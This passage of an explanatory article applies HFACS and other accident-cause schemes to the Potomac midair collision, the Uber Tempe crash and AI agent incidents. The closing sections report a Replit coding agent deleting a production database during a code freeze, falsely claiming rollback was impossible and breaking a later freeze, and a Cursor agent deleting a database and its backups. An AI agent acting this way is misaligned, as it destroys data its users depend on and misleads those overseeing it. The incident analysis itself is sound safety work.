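# Applying HFACS, FMEA and other accident-cause classifications to AI incidents

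## How safety science classifies the causes of accidents

Accident-cause classifications are standard sets of categories that investigators use to sort what went wrong before an accident. Airlines, armed forces and engineering firms use them to compare accidents and decide what to change. The best known in aviation is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels, from the acts of front-line staff up to decisions at the top of the organisation. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) instead, in which they list the ways each part or step can fail and rank them by which to address first.

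Researchers now apply these schemes to AI incidents as well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. Many of the systems involved learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so a harmful output may not be caused by a faulty line of code.

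### The Swiss cheese model

HFACS grew out of the work of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two views of mistakes. In the person approach, accidents come from forgetful, careless or reckless individuals, and the remedy is retraining, discipline or another written procedure. In the system approach, people will always make errors, and investigators should ask why the defences against those errors failed.

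Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, and James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely does harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

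The holes in a system's defences come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or procedure writers created earlier, and it can go unnoticed for years until other failures combine with it. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and time pressure, make errors more likely. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave lasting gaps in the defences. In Reason's account, any strategic decision can introduce a latent condition, even if the decision was not a mistake. He argued for looking for latent conditions because an organisation can find and repair them before anyone gets hurt, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

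A collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 had causes of both kinds. An Army Black Hawk helicopter, flying south along the Potomac at night, struck a regional jet on its final approach to Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. About two minutes before the collision, the tower controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear by eye. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency that she chairs. Several aircraft lay ahead of the helicopter, each visible only as a point of light, and the active failure was that the pilot had probably picked out the wrong one.

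The latent conditions were much older. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had routed helicopters close to the approach path of one of the runways, with a ceiling of 200 feet, although the permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter system could add up to more than 100 feet. Investigators found that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights they reviewed along that stretch had gone above the ceiling at some point. After a near miss in 2013, a group of tower controllers had proposed moving or abolishing the route, without success. On the night of the collision, a supervisor had left one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, though enough staff were present to divide the work. *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (Thurber, 2026) reports that the board's statement of probable cause begins with the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations.

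### From the model to HFACS

Reason's Swiss cheese model gives investigators grounds to look beyond the cockpit but doesn't list what to look for. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) complained that the model never defines what the holes in the cheese are in everyday operations. They cited estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Most accident databases were not based on a theory of error, so analysts could not easily find out which kinds of error were most common or whether a safety programme had reduced them. In their view, research funding followed fashion and individual researchers' interests.

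HFACS began as a classification for the US Navy and Marine Corps, derived from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. Its developers first called it the Taxonomy of Unsafe Operations, then refined it into HFACS with data from the Army, the Air Force, the NTSB and the FAA. By 2000, analysts had applied it to about 1,000 military aviation accidents.

The usual version has 19 categories: five kinds of unsafe act, seven preconditions, four kinds of unsafe supervision and three organisational influences.

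| Level | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique in a well-practised task, such as a missed checklist item |
| | Decision error | An action that goes as intended but follows a plan unsuited to the situation |
| | Perceptual error | A wrong response to poor or misleading sensory information |
| | Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking that those in authority tolerate |
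| | Exceptional violation | An isolated breach, neither typical of the person nor condoned by management |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states | Distraction, fixation, mental fatigue, overconfidence |
| | Adverse physiological states | Illness, effects of medication, physical fatigue, spatial disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitations | Demands beyond a person's senses, speed, strength or aptitude |
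| | Crew resource management | Poor communication or coordination within a crew or with others, such as air traffic control |
| | Personal readiness | Arriving unfit for duty, for instance without the required rest |
| | Physical environment | Weather, darkness, noise, terrain |
| | Technological environment | The design of controls, displays, warnings and automation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Missing guidance, training or oversight |
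| | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or crew pairings that put people at unacceptable risk |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | A deficiency that a supervisor knows about and allows to continue |
| | Supervisory violations | Wilful disregard of rules by a supervisor, such as letting an unqualified pilot fly |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | The allocation of staff, money and equipment |
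| | Organisational climate | Chain of command, policies and culture |
| | Organisational process | Procedures, work tempo, incentives and formal oversight |

The number of categories is less settled than the four levels. Shappell and Wiegmann's 2000 report had 17, because it lacked the two environment categories, and later versions have between 18 and 20. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (Chan and Li, 2023) counts 18 because it treats violations as a single category. The US Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) also has 18, but a different set, which includes three kinds of unsafe act and four organisational influences. It divides these categories into about a hundred "nano-codes". Some causes have also changed level between editions. The military version once classed misjudging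 a changing environment as a precondition and now classes it as an unsafe act.

Several of the boundaries depend on fine distinctions. An error is a mental or physical activity that fails to achieve its intended outcome, while a violation is a wilful departure from the rules, so a coder has to know something about what the person knew and meant to do. In Shappell and Wiegmann's scheme, a visual illusion is a precondition, and the pilot's mistaken response to it is the perceptual error. Breaking the rules on rest before a flight is classed under personal readiness, not as a violation at the level of unsafe acts, because the breach usually happens outside the cockpit and has no immediate effect. The levels therefore classify causes by their place in the chain of events, not by how much blame they deserve.

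### How investigators assign the codes

Under the Department of Defense procedure, investigators classify the causes of an accident only after working out what happened and why. They first reconstruct the sequence of events, identify each abnormal event and ask why it happened. Eight questions guide them, covering the active failure itself, the person's physical and mental condition, the operating environment, training, supervisors' decisions, communication within the team, resources and written standards. Second, they work out how the causes relate to one another, separating those that led to the unsafe act from those that only made the injury or damage worse. Third, they choose codes for the causes from the classification's list. Fourth, they write a statement linking each code to the evidence. If they struggle to write one, the code probably does not belong.

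This order helps keep investigators from choosing an attractive category first and then looking for facts to fit it. Investigators should drop codes that remain contentious, and they need not assign a set number. However, they must pair every unsafe act with at least one precondition. This rule stops an investigation from ending at "pilot error", but it also commits the coder to finding something at the second level even if the record contains little evidence for it.

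The Washington collision shows roughly how the sorting would work. The instructor pilot expected traffic to come from the usual direction, which is an adverse mental state. Darkness belongs to the physical environment, and the helicopter's lack of an integrated traffic display belongs to the technological environment. The decision to keep two control positions combined is a supervisory factor, and the FAA's failure to act on the proposals to move the route is an organisational one.

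The unsafe act is harder to classify. If the pilot mistook one light for another, he made a perceptual error. But the speed of his reply suggested to the board that he had answered by rote, without identifying the jet at all, which looks more like a skill-based error. A coder could also fairly classify his request for visual separation as a decision error, because he had so little information. The category is open to argument even though the facts are unusually well documented, which is why researchers measure how much coders agree.

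The case also involves two organisations. The pilot belonged to the Army, while the route and the control tower belonged to the FAA, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. Chan and Li consider it a weakness of HFACS that all four of its levels lie within one organisation. Two other approaches extend beyond a single organisation. AcciMap is a diagram that links causes from equipment up to government, and the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints.

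### What the codes are for

Cause codes are useful mainly for comparing many accidents, since a code adds little to a good report on a single one. In *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps*, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed every tactical jet and helicopter flight mishap of the most serious class in US naval aviation from 1990 to 1996. Human error contributed to more than 75 per cent of them. Among the mishaps that involved aircrew, about 56 per cent included at least one failure of crew resource management. That share, which no single crash report could have revealed, gives a safety manager grounds for spending money on team training. Repeating the count some years later helps indicate whether the training worked.

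Counts of accident causes drawn from investigation reports reflect what the investigators tended to examine. Shappell and Wiegmann observed that most investigations had concentrated on the aircrew and had therefore found most of their causes there. A low count for organisational influences may mean that organisations seldom contributed to accidents, or that investigators did not look for their contribution.

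The codes also help investigators choose a remedy. If a pilot's violation was routine, someone in authority was tolerating it, so Shappell and Wiegmann advise investigators to look further up the chain of command for whoever was failing to enforce the rule. An exceptional violation does not point to anyone higher up and is much harder to predict. Safety managers can search for remedies more systematically with the Human Factors Intervention Matrix, described by Chan and Li. They set each HFACS category against five kinds of intervention, directed at the organisation, the crew, the technology, the task or the physical environment. They then judge each candidate intervention by its cost, acceptability, feasibility, effectiveness and sustainability.

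Other industries have adopted the scheme. *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths*, a study of accidents in chemical storage, lists applications in coal mining, shipping, construction and rail. These industries had to translate aviation terms such as crew resource management, which refers to communication and coordination in general, but they were still applying the scheme to human operators.

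### The operator HFACS assumes

HFACS assumes a human at the front line. The Department of Defense version defines unsafe acts as those of the "mishap person", and the coder works outward from that person to whatever influenced them. Automation is included only as an influence on a person who then acts. One code under the technological environment covers an automated system that created a hazardous condition, and over-reliance on automation is listed as one possible source of a person's inattention.

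This works well enough for a misleading altimeter, but it is harder to apply when a trained model does part of the operator's work. The model may steer a car or carry out a task on a company's computers, and its output may be the last act before the harm. A coder can record that output as an unsafe act, but the definitions of error and violation depend on attention, intention and wilful disregard, and it is unclear which of these a model has. Alternatively, the coder can treat the model as equipment and file it under the technological environment. The coder must then attribute the unsafe act to a person, perhaps a safety driver or a user who had only seconds to step in, or leave the first level of the scheme empty.

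## HFACS applied to a fatal automated-vehicle crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Although Uber rewrote much of the software within a year, the crash is still a useful test of HFACS because the scheme was applied to it before the investigation was finished. Stanton (2019) coded the crash in March 2019 from a preliminary report and press coverage, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), followed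 in November with a much fuller record. A second coding from that record shows which of the first codes are still supported.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The software detected each object near the car and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". For most classes, it also assumed a goal. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue in that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions (its tracking history). If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

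Three of the rules behind these predictions proved important. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. It gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Herzberg was walking from the median towards the far side of the road as the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet away. The software kept tracking her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

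| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
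| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the evidence that the object was moving sideways across the road. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

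The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt change in braking. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they built in a one-second delay called action suppression. During that second the software did not brake while it rechecked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her that the delay had begun.

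When the one-second period ended, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard only to reduce the severity of the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

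The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it shut down whenever Uber's software took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes two reasons to the companies. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, which the car either avoided or hit only after slowing significantly.

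### The operator and the company

The operator had to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On this trip she was streaming a television show on her own phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time. The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes.

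Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions posters about the ban next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its policy prescribed dismissal for using a phone while driving, but the company dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

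Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then combined the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. It argued that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do both. The company had a technical team for system safety, but it had no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered a safety manager's duties.

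The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails), and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian in its statement of probable cause.

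### Stanton's coding

Stanton applied HFACS as one of eight methods that he was comparing. He identified twelve failures and placed them in ten categories.

| Level | Category | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Organisational process | Uber did not identify risky behaviour in the testing programme |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | The driver had too many tasks |
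| | Failure to correct a problem | Plans for testing did not identify risky behaviour by drivers |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment | Paving on the median looked like a crossing |
| | Physical environment | The signs against crossing were unlit |
| | Technological environment | Uber had disabled Volvo's braking system |
| | Technological environment | The software misclassified the obstacle |
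| | Adverse physiological state | The pedestrian was intoxicated |
| | Physical or mental limitations | The driver's tasks conflicted |
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | The pedestrian did not use the crossing |
| | Perceptual error | The driver lost awareness of the road |
| | Routine violation | The driver was allegedly watching a show on her phone |

This is a good result for a coding made without the full investigation. The table already lists the phone, the demands on a lone driver, the disabled braking system and Uber's failure to look for risky behaviour. A reader with only this table would know to examine the company's management as well as the driver.

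Stanton attributed two of the three unsafe acts to the driver and the third to the pedestrian. Stanton treated the software as part of the driver's surroundings and coded its misclassification as a precondition, in the same category as a badly designed display. That is a natural choice under the standard definitions, and it avoids deciding whether a model can commit an unsafe act. But HFACS defines a precondition as something that makes an unsafe act more likely, and the misclassification did not do that. The driver had been looking at her phone on and off since the start of the trip and could not have known how the software had classed the object. The misclassification did not influence the pedestrian's decision to cross either. The collision happened because the software and the driver failed separately at the same time.

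Stanton also had some of the facts wrong, through no fault of his own. He believed that Uber's software had signalled Volvo's system to brake and that nothing happened because engineers had switched that system off. In fact, Uber's software was designed to hold back its own braking, and the disabled Volvo system was a separate lost defence. This error affects the coding, because his table has no entry for the one-second delay or for the rule against braking to soften an impact.

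### Recoding the crash with the final findings

The recoding below is original to this reference, not taken from Stanton or the NTSB, and another coder could reasonably differ on several entries. It uses the 19-category version of HFACS and includes a code only where the final findings show both what happened and how it contributed to the crash. This excludes some real deficiencies. For example, Uber applied its drug-testing policy sporadically and never tested this operator, but investigators found no evidence that she was impaired, so the lapse is at most a symptom of the company's safety culture.

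| Cause | Stanton's category | Recoded category | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator did the work of two | Inadequate supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | Moved |
| Supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings | Failure to correct a problem (as poor planning) | Inadequate supervision | Moved |
| The operator failed to notice a visible pedestrian | Perceptual error | Skill-based error | Moved |
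| The operator had grown complacent about the automation | None | Adverse mental state | Added |
| Uber caught 18 operators using phones but did not start regular checks | None | Failure to correct a known problem | Added |
| Uber had no dedicated safety manager or operational safety division | None | Resource management | Added |
| The company had an inadequate safety culture | None | Organisational climate | Added |
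| Uber did not plan for the software's known limits | None | Organisational process | Added |
| The software discarded tracking history when the class changed | None | Technological environment | Added |
| The software gave pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks | None | Technological environment | Added |
| The software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator | None | Technological environment | Added |
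| The software would not brake hard just to soften an impact | None | Technological environment | Added |
| Arizona's transport department did little to oversee testing | None | No category available | Not coded |

The three reclassifications follow from the HFACS definitions. The operator's lapse fits skill-based error better than perceptual error because nothing misled her senses. She had a clear view of a lit road but was looking elsewhere. Sending out one person instead of two is a decision about crewing, which HFACS places under planned inappropriate operations. The failure to identify risky behaviour moves out of "failure to correct a known problem", where Stanton put it, because nobody can knowingly tolerate a risk they have not identified. The 18 earlier breaches do fit that category, because the company knew that operators were using phones and still left the recordings largely unwatched.

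Stanton's other nine entries stay in their categories, though the evidence behind them has changed. For example, the operator's conflicting tasks were classed under physical or mental limitations. She did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes and it displayed nothing that needed a response, so competing demands do not explain why she missed the pedestrian. The category still applies because, according to research cited by the NTSB, people are consistently very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had given one person a task that few people can do well for hours, and the software's good record made it harder.

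The phone violation is now well established because streaming records cover the whole trip. Whether it was routine is less clear, because that depends on whether the company tolerated such breaches. The company had dismissed nine people for breaking the phone rule, which suggests it did not tolerate them. But it kept nine others whom it should have dismissed under its own policy, and it rarely checked for violations. The recoding keeps "routine" because people are more likely to break a poorly enforced rule habitually. A coder who gave more weight to the dismissals could choose "exceptional".

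The pedestrian's act is even harder to classify. Investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. Only the last is clearly a decision error. Crossing there also broke Arizona law, but the evidence for a wilful violation is weak because it is uncertain whether she had seen the signs. At least two of the four signs faced the roadway, and after the crash the city made all four double-sided so that people on the median could read them too. Investigators never found out how she had reached the median. Methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her judgement, but its presence does not show which category applies.

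The final report adds the most evidence for the organisational codes. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they routinely met such people. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the engineers had not programmed the software to assume that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and the company had removed the second operator and Volvo's braking system, both of which might have compensated. Each decision had a technical or commercial reason, but the NTSB criticised Uber for not assessing their combined effect on safety, which is a failure of organisational process.

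Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in a concurring statement that Uber's management, like the operator, had grown complacent. In his account, the company dropped the second person because testing was going well. HFACS can record both, but it classifies the operator's complacency as a mental state and the management's as organisational climate, so a count of codes would not show that they were the same mistake.

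The recoding has no category for the NTSB's finding that Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, which was one of the contributing factors. HFACS covers a single organisation, and Arizona's transport department is outside it. Stanton pointed out that some later versions of HFACS add a level for government.

### One code for six technical faults

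The recoding uses 14 categories where Stanton used 10, and most of the new detail concerns the operator's supervisors and the company's management. It adds four technical faults to Stanton's two but no new technical categories. All six are classified under "technological environment": the misclassification, the discarded tracking history, the missing goal for pedestrians, the delay in braking, the lack of braking to mitigate the impact, and the disabled Volvo system.

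These faults needed different repairs. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority over the brakes. When Uber ran the crash data through the revised software, it identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake in time to avoid her. Uber conducted this test itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each repair contributed.

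The code "technological environment" would not have led an engineer to any of these repairs. It applies both to a system that recognises a person but predicts the wrong path and to one that predicts the right path but is not allowed to brake. In a crash database, a rising count under this code could reflect worse perception, more cautious braking rules or poorly designed dashboards.

The misclassification is the least understood of the six faults. The other five came from rules or choices that Uber's engineers could state and change, but the NTSB's published findings do not establish why the software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The final report in one place links the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and the absence of any provision for jaywalkers. Elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians but that identifying objects is difficult for any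 automated driving system. The lack of a crosswalk explains why the software would not have predicted that a pedestrian would cross, but it does not clearly explain why the software failed to recognise one.

The classification may have been unstable because the software had learned from too few examples of people pushing bicycles, or because its sensors disagreed at that distance. The software also gave priority to newer observations, which could have added to the instability. More training examples would help with the first problem but do little for the others. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the training data, the classifier's confidence in each class and the separate output of each sensor, none of which the final report includes. HFACS doesn't prompt investigators to ask for them, because its questions about technology concern how equipment affected a person.

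This gap arguably matters little for a test car with a trained person at the wheel. The NTSB reasoned that a prototype is bound to make mistakes, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around it. On that view, the important question is why Uber relied on a single, poorly supervised operator, and HFACS is well suited to answering it. The argument is weaker for a vehicle with nobody on board to take over, where safety depends much more on whether the software recognises what is in front of it.

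## Unsafe acts: can a model make an error or break a rule?

In the Tempe crash, a coder could fill the first level of HFACS with the acts of two people and treat the software as part of their surroundings. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as code, browsers and accounts. An agent may take many steps unobserved, and the last act before the harm may be a command that no person wrote or approved. To record that command as an unsafe act, a coder must choose from five categories that Shappell and Wiegmann devised for aircrew.

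### What separates the categories

Coders tell the categories apart by asking whether the person intended the act, whether they knew the rule they broke, and whether anyone in authority tolerated the breach.

Slips and bad plans differ in whether the person acted as intended. A pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear has made a skill-based error, while one who follows the wrong procedure in an emergency because they believe it is right has made a decision error. A perceptual error occurs when someone acts on a mistaken perception of their surroundings. For example, a pilot approaching over dark, featureless ground can believe the aircraft is higher than it is and fly into the terrain.

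Breaking a rule counts as a violation, rather than an error, only if the person knows the rule. A violation is routine if the authorities tolerate it and exceptional otherwise. In Shappell and Wiegmann's example, a driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone where the police ignore small excesses commits a routine violation, while an isolated drive at 105 mph is an exceptional one. The Department of Defense version of HFACS replaces "violation" with "known deviation" and offers three codes for it: a work-around that seemed the best course at the time, a widespread habit, and indiscipline.

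Investigators infer a person's intention from interviews, recordings and past behaviour. For a learned system (one whose behaviour comes from training on data), the nearest equivalent is the record of what it wrote and ran before the harm. If an agent's plan included deleting a table and its command deleted that table, the act went as planned. If the plan was to clear a test copy and the command affected live data, the act looks more like a slip. Written plans are imperfect evidence because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its output.

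Investigators can also restore a model's inputs and run it again many times, which they could never do with a pilot. A deletion in most runs would suggest a stable response to the situation, while a deletion in one run out of a thousand would suggest something closer to a lapse. The test works only if someone has kept the inputs and the same version of the model is still available.

Investigators can partly test whether a model knew a rule. They can first check whether the rule was in the model's input when it acted. The user may never have stated it, or the scaffolding (the code that assembles a model's inputs and connects it to tools) may have cut off the early part of a long conversation. If the rule was there, they can check whether the model restates it correctly and recognises that the command would break it. Even if the model does both, that would not show that the rule influenced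 it when it acted. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model carried out an attack on a software project, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. These checks can therefore show that a rule was available to a model, but not that the model wilfully disregarded it, which is what makes a pilot's act a violation.

Tolerance is the easiest to investigate because it concerns people. Investigators can examine earlier complaints, pre-release test results and the developer's response to both. A developer that has seen its agent ignore instructions and releases it unchanged is tolerating the behaviour, much like a commander who overlooks low flying. A developer may also be encouraging breaches without noticing if it rewards the model during training for finishing tasks without checking how it finished them.

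### The Replit deletion

On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, posted on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his company's database. Replit's service builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) also quotes his standing instruction that the agent must show all proposed changes before making them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the production database, which the live application uses.

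The agent then falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. The next day he tried to impose another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

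Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. He also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

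These press accounts are based on Lemkin's posts and screenshots and on Masad's replies. They do not include a log of the agent's commands or the text that the model received. Lemkin also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, but The Register places that remark beside his complaint about 4,000 invented records, so it is weak evidence of how often he had told the agent about the freeze.

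### The deletion as an error and as a violation

The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. If the empty results were misleading, the deletion fits a perceptual error, with the faulty results as its precondition. If the agent read the results correctly and planned the deletion as a sensible repair, the deletion fits a decision error. If the freeze instruction was no longer in the model's input, the closest match is a memory failure, which is a skill-based error. In each case the remedy is to give the agent better information or a better procedure.

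To code the deletion as a violation, a coder would need evidence that the freeze was in the input and that the agent ran the command anyway. The second breach, on 20 July, suggests a habit, which favours coding the violation as "routine". Under HFACS, the investigator would then look at whoever should have enforced the rule. Lemkin complained that Replit's product offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the investigator would examine the company's design decisions. However, the repetition does not establish that Replit tolerated such breaches, because the accounts do not show that it knew of any before 18 July and accepted them.

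| Code | What the evidence would have to show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | The freeze had dropped out of the input, or the command reached a different database from the one in the plan | Restate the freeze before every command and label databases clearly |
| Perceptual error | The queries came back empty although the database still held data | Make the query tool report a failed query as a failure |
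| Decision error | The agent's plan treated deletion as a repair and overlooked the freeze | Supply better documentation and require a person to approve deletions |
| Routine violation | The freeze was in the input, the agent's output acknowledged it, and Replit had let similar breaches pass | Block changes outside the model and find out who released the product without a block |
| Exceptional violation | The freeze was in the input and acknowledged, but such breaches were rare and Replit did not condone them | Limit the damage with backups and narrow permissions, because the next breach will be hard to predict |

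Even when people commit unsafe acts, errors can be hard to distinguish from rule-breaking. In the Department of Defense version of HFACS, ignoring a warning is an error if the person understood it but put it aside to deal with what seemed a greater immediate threat. Setting aside a published policy to pursue what seemed the best course is a work-around, which counts as a known deviation rather than an error. An agent that treated empty query results as an emergency and overrode the freeze could fit either description, depending on whether the person classifying the incident regards the freeze as a warning or a policy.

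Replit's main remedy was to stop an agent working in development from reaching the production database, which protects the data from that agent whichever row of the table is correct. The classification matters more for changing the agent's behaviour. Training a model to respect freezes will not help if the freeze instruction was missing from its input, and repeating the instruction will not help much if it was already there.

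The false statement about the rollback was a separate act and needs its own code. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. This finding and Masad's remark about missing documentation support coding the statement as a decision error made without the relevant information. To call the statement a lie, a coder would need evidence that the agent had the correct information and that its output misrepresented that information.

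### Why the confession is weak evidence

In its messages after the deletion, the agent described a catastrophic error of judgement, panic and a breach of explicit instructions. A coder could classify the act as a violation directly from these messages, but they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent's admission, quoted in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), repeats nearly every word of his question. He also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100. A language model continues the text it receives, so an accusation worded like this one makes a contrite reply likely, whatever caused the deletion.

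The agent also reported that the data could not be recovered, but it was recovered. The agent's account of its own panic deserves no more trust than its account of the rollback, and is much harder to check. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's report instead of relying on it.

Shappell and Wiegmann observe that pilots, too, often have little explanation when confronted with an exceptional violation. But an investigator can check a pilot's account against cockpit recordings and colleagues' testimony, and needs equivalent records for an agent. The agent's confession is still useful as a source of leads. An investigator could check the log to see whether the queries really came back empty before the deletion, and the saved input to see whether it included the instruction about proposed changes at the time.

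Wang and colleagues describe a later case in which a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in about nine seconds. The agent afterwards wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. The access token it used had been issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. The agent's confession could lead an analyst to classify the incident as a violation and pay less attention to the token's permissions, which are a better-documented cause and a fault that an engineer can find and repair.

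### The model as operator

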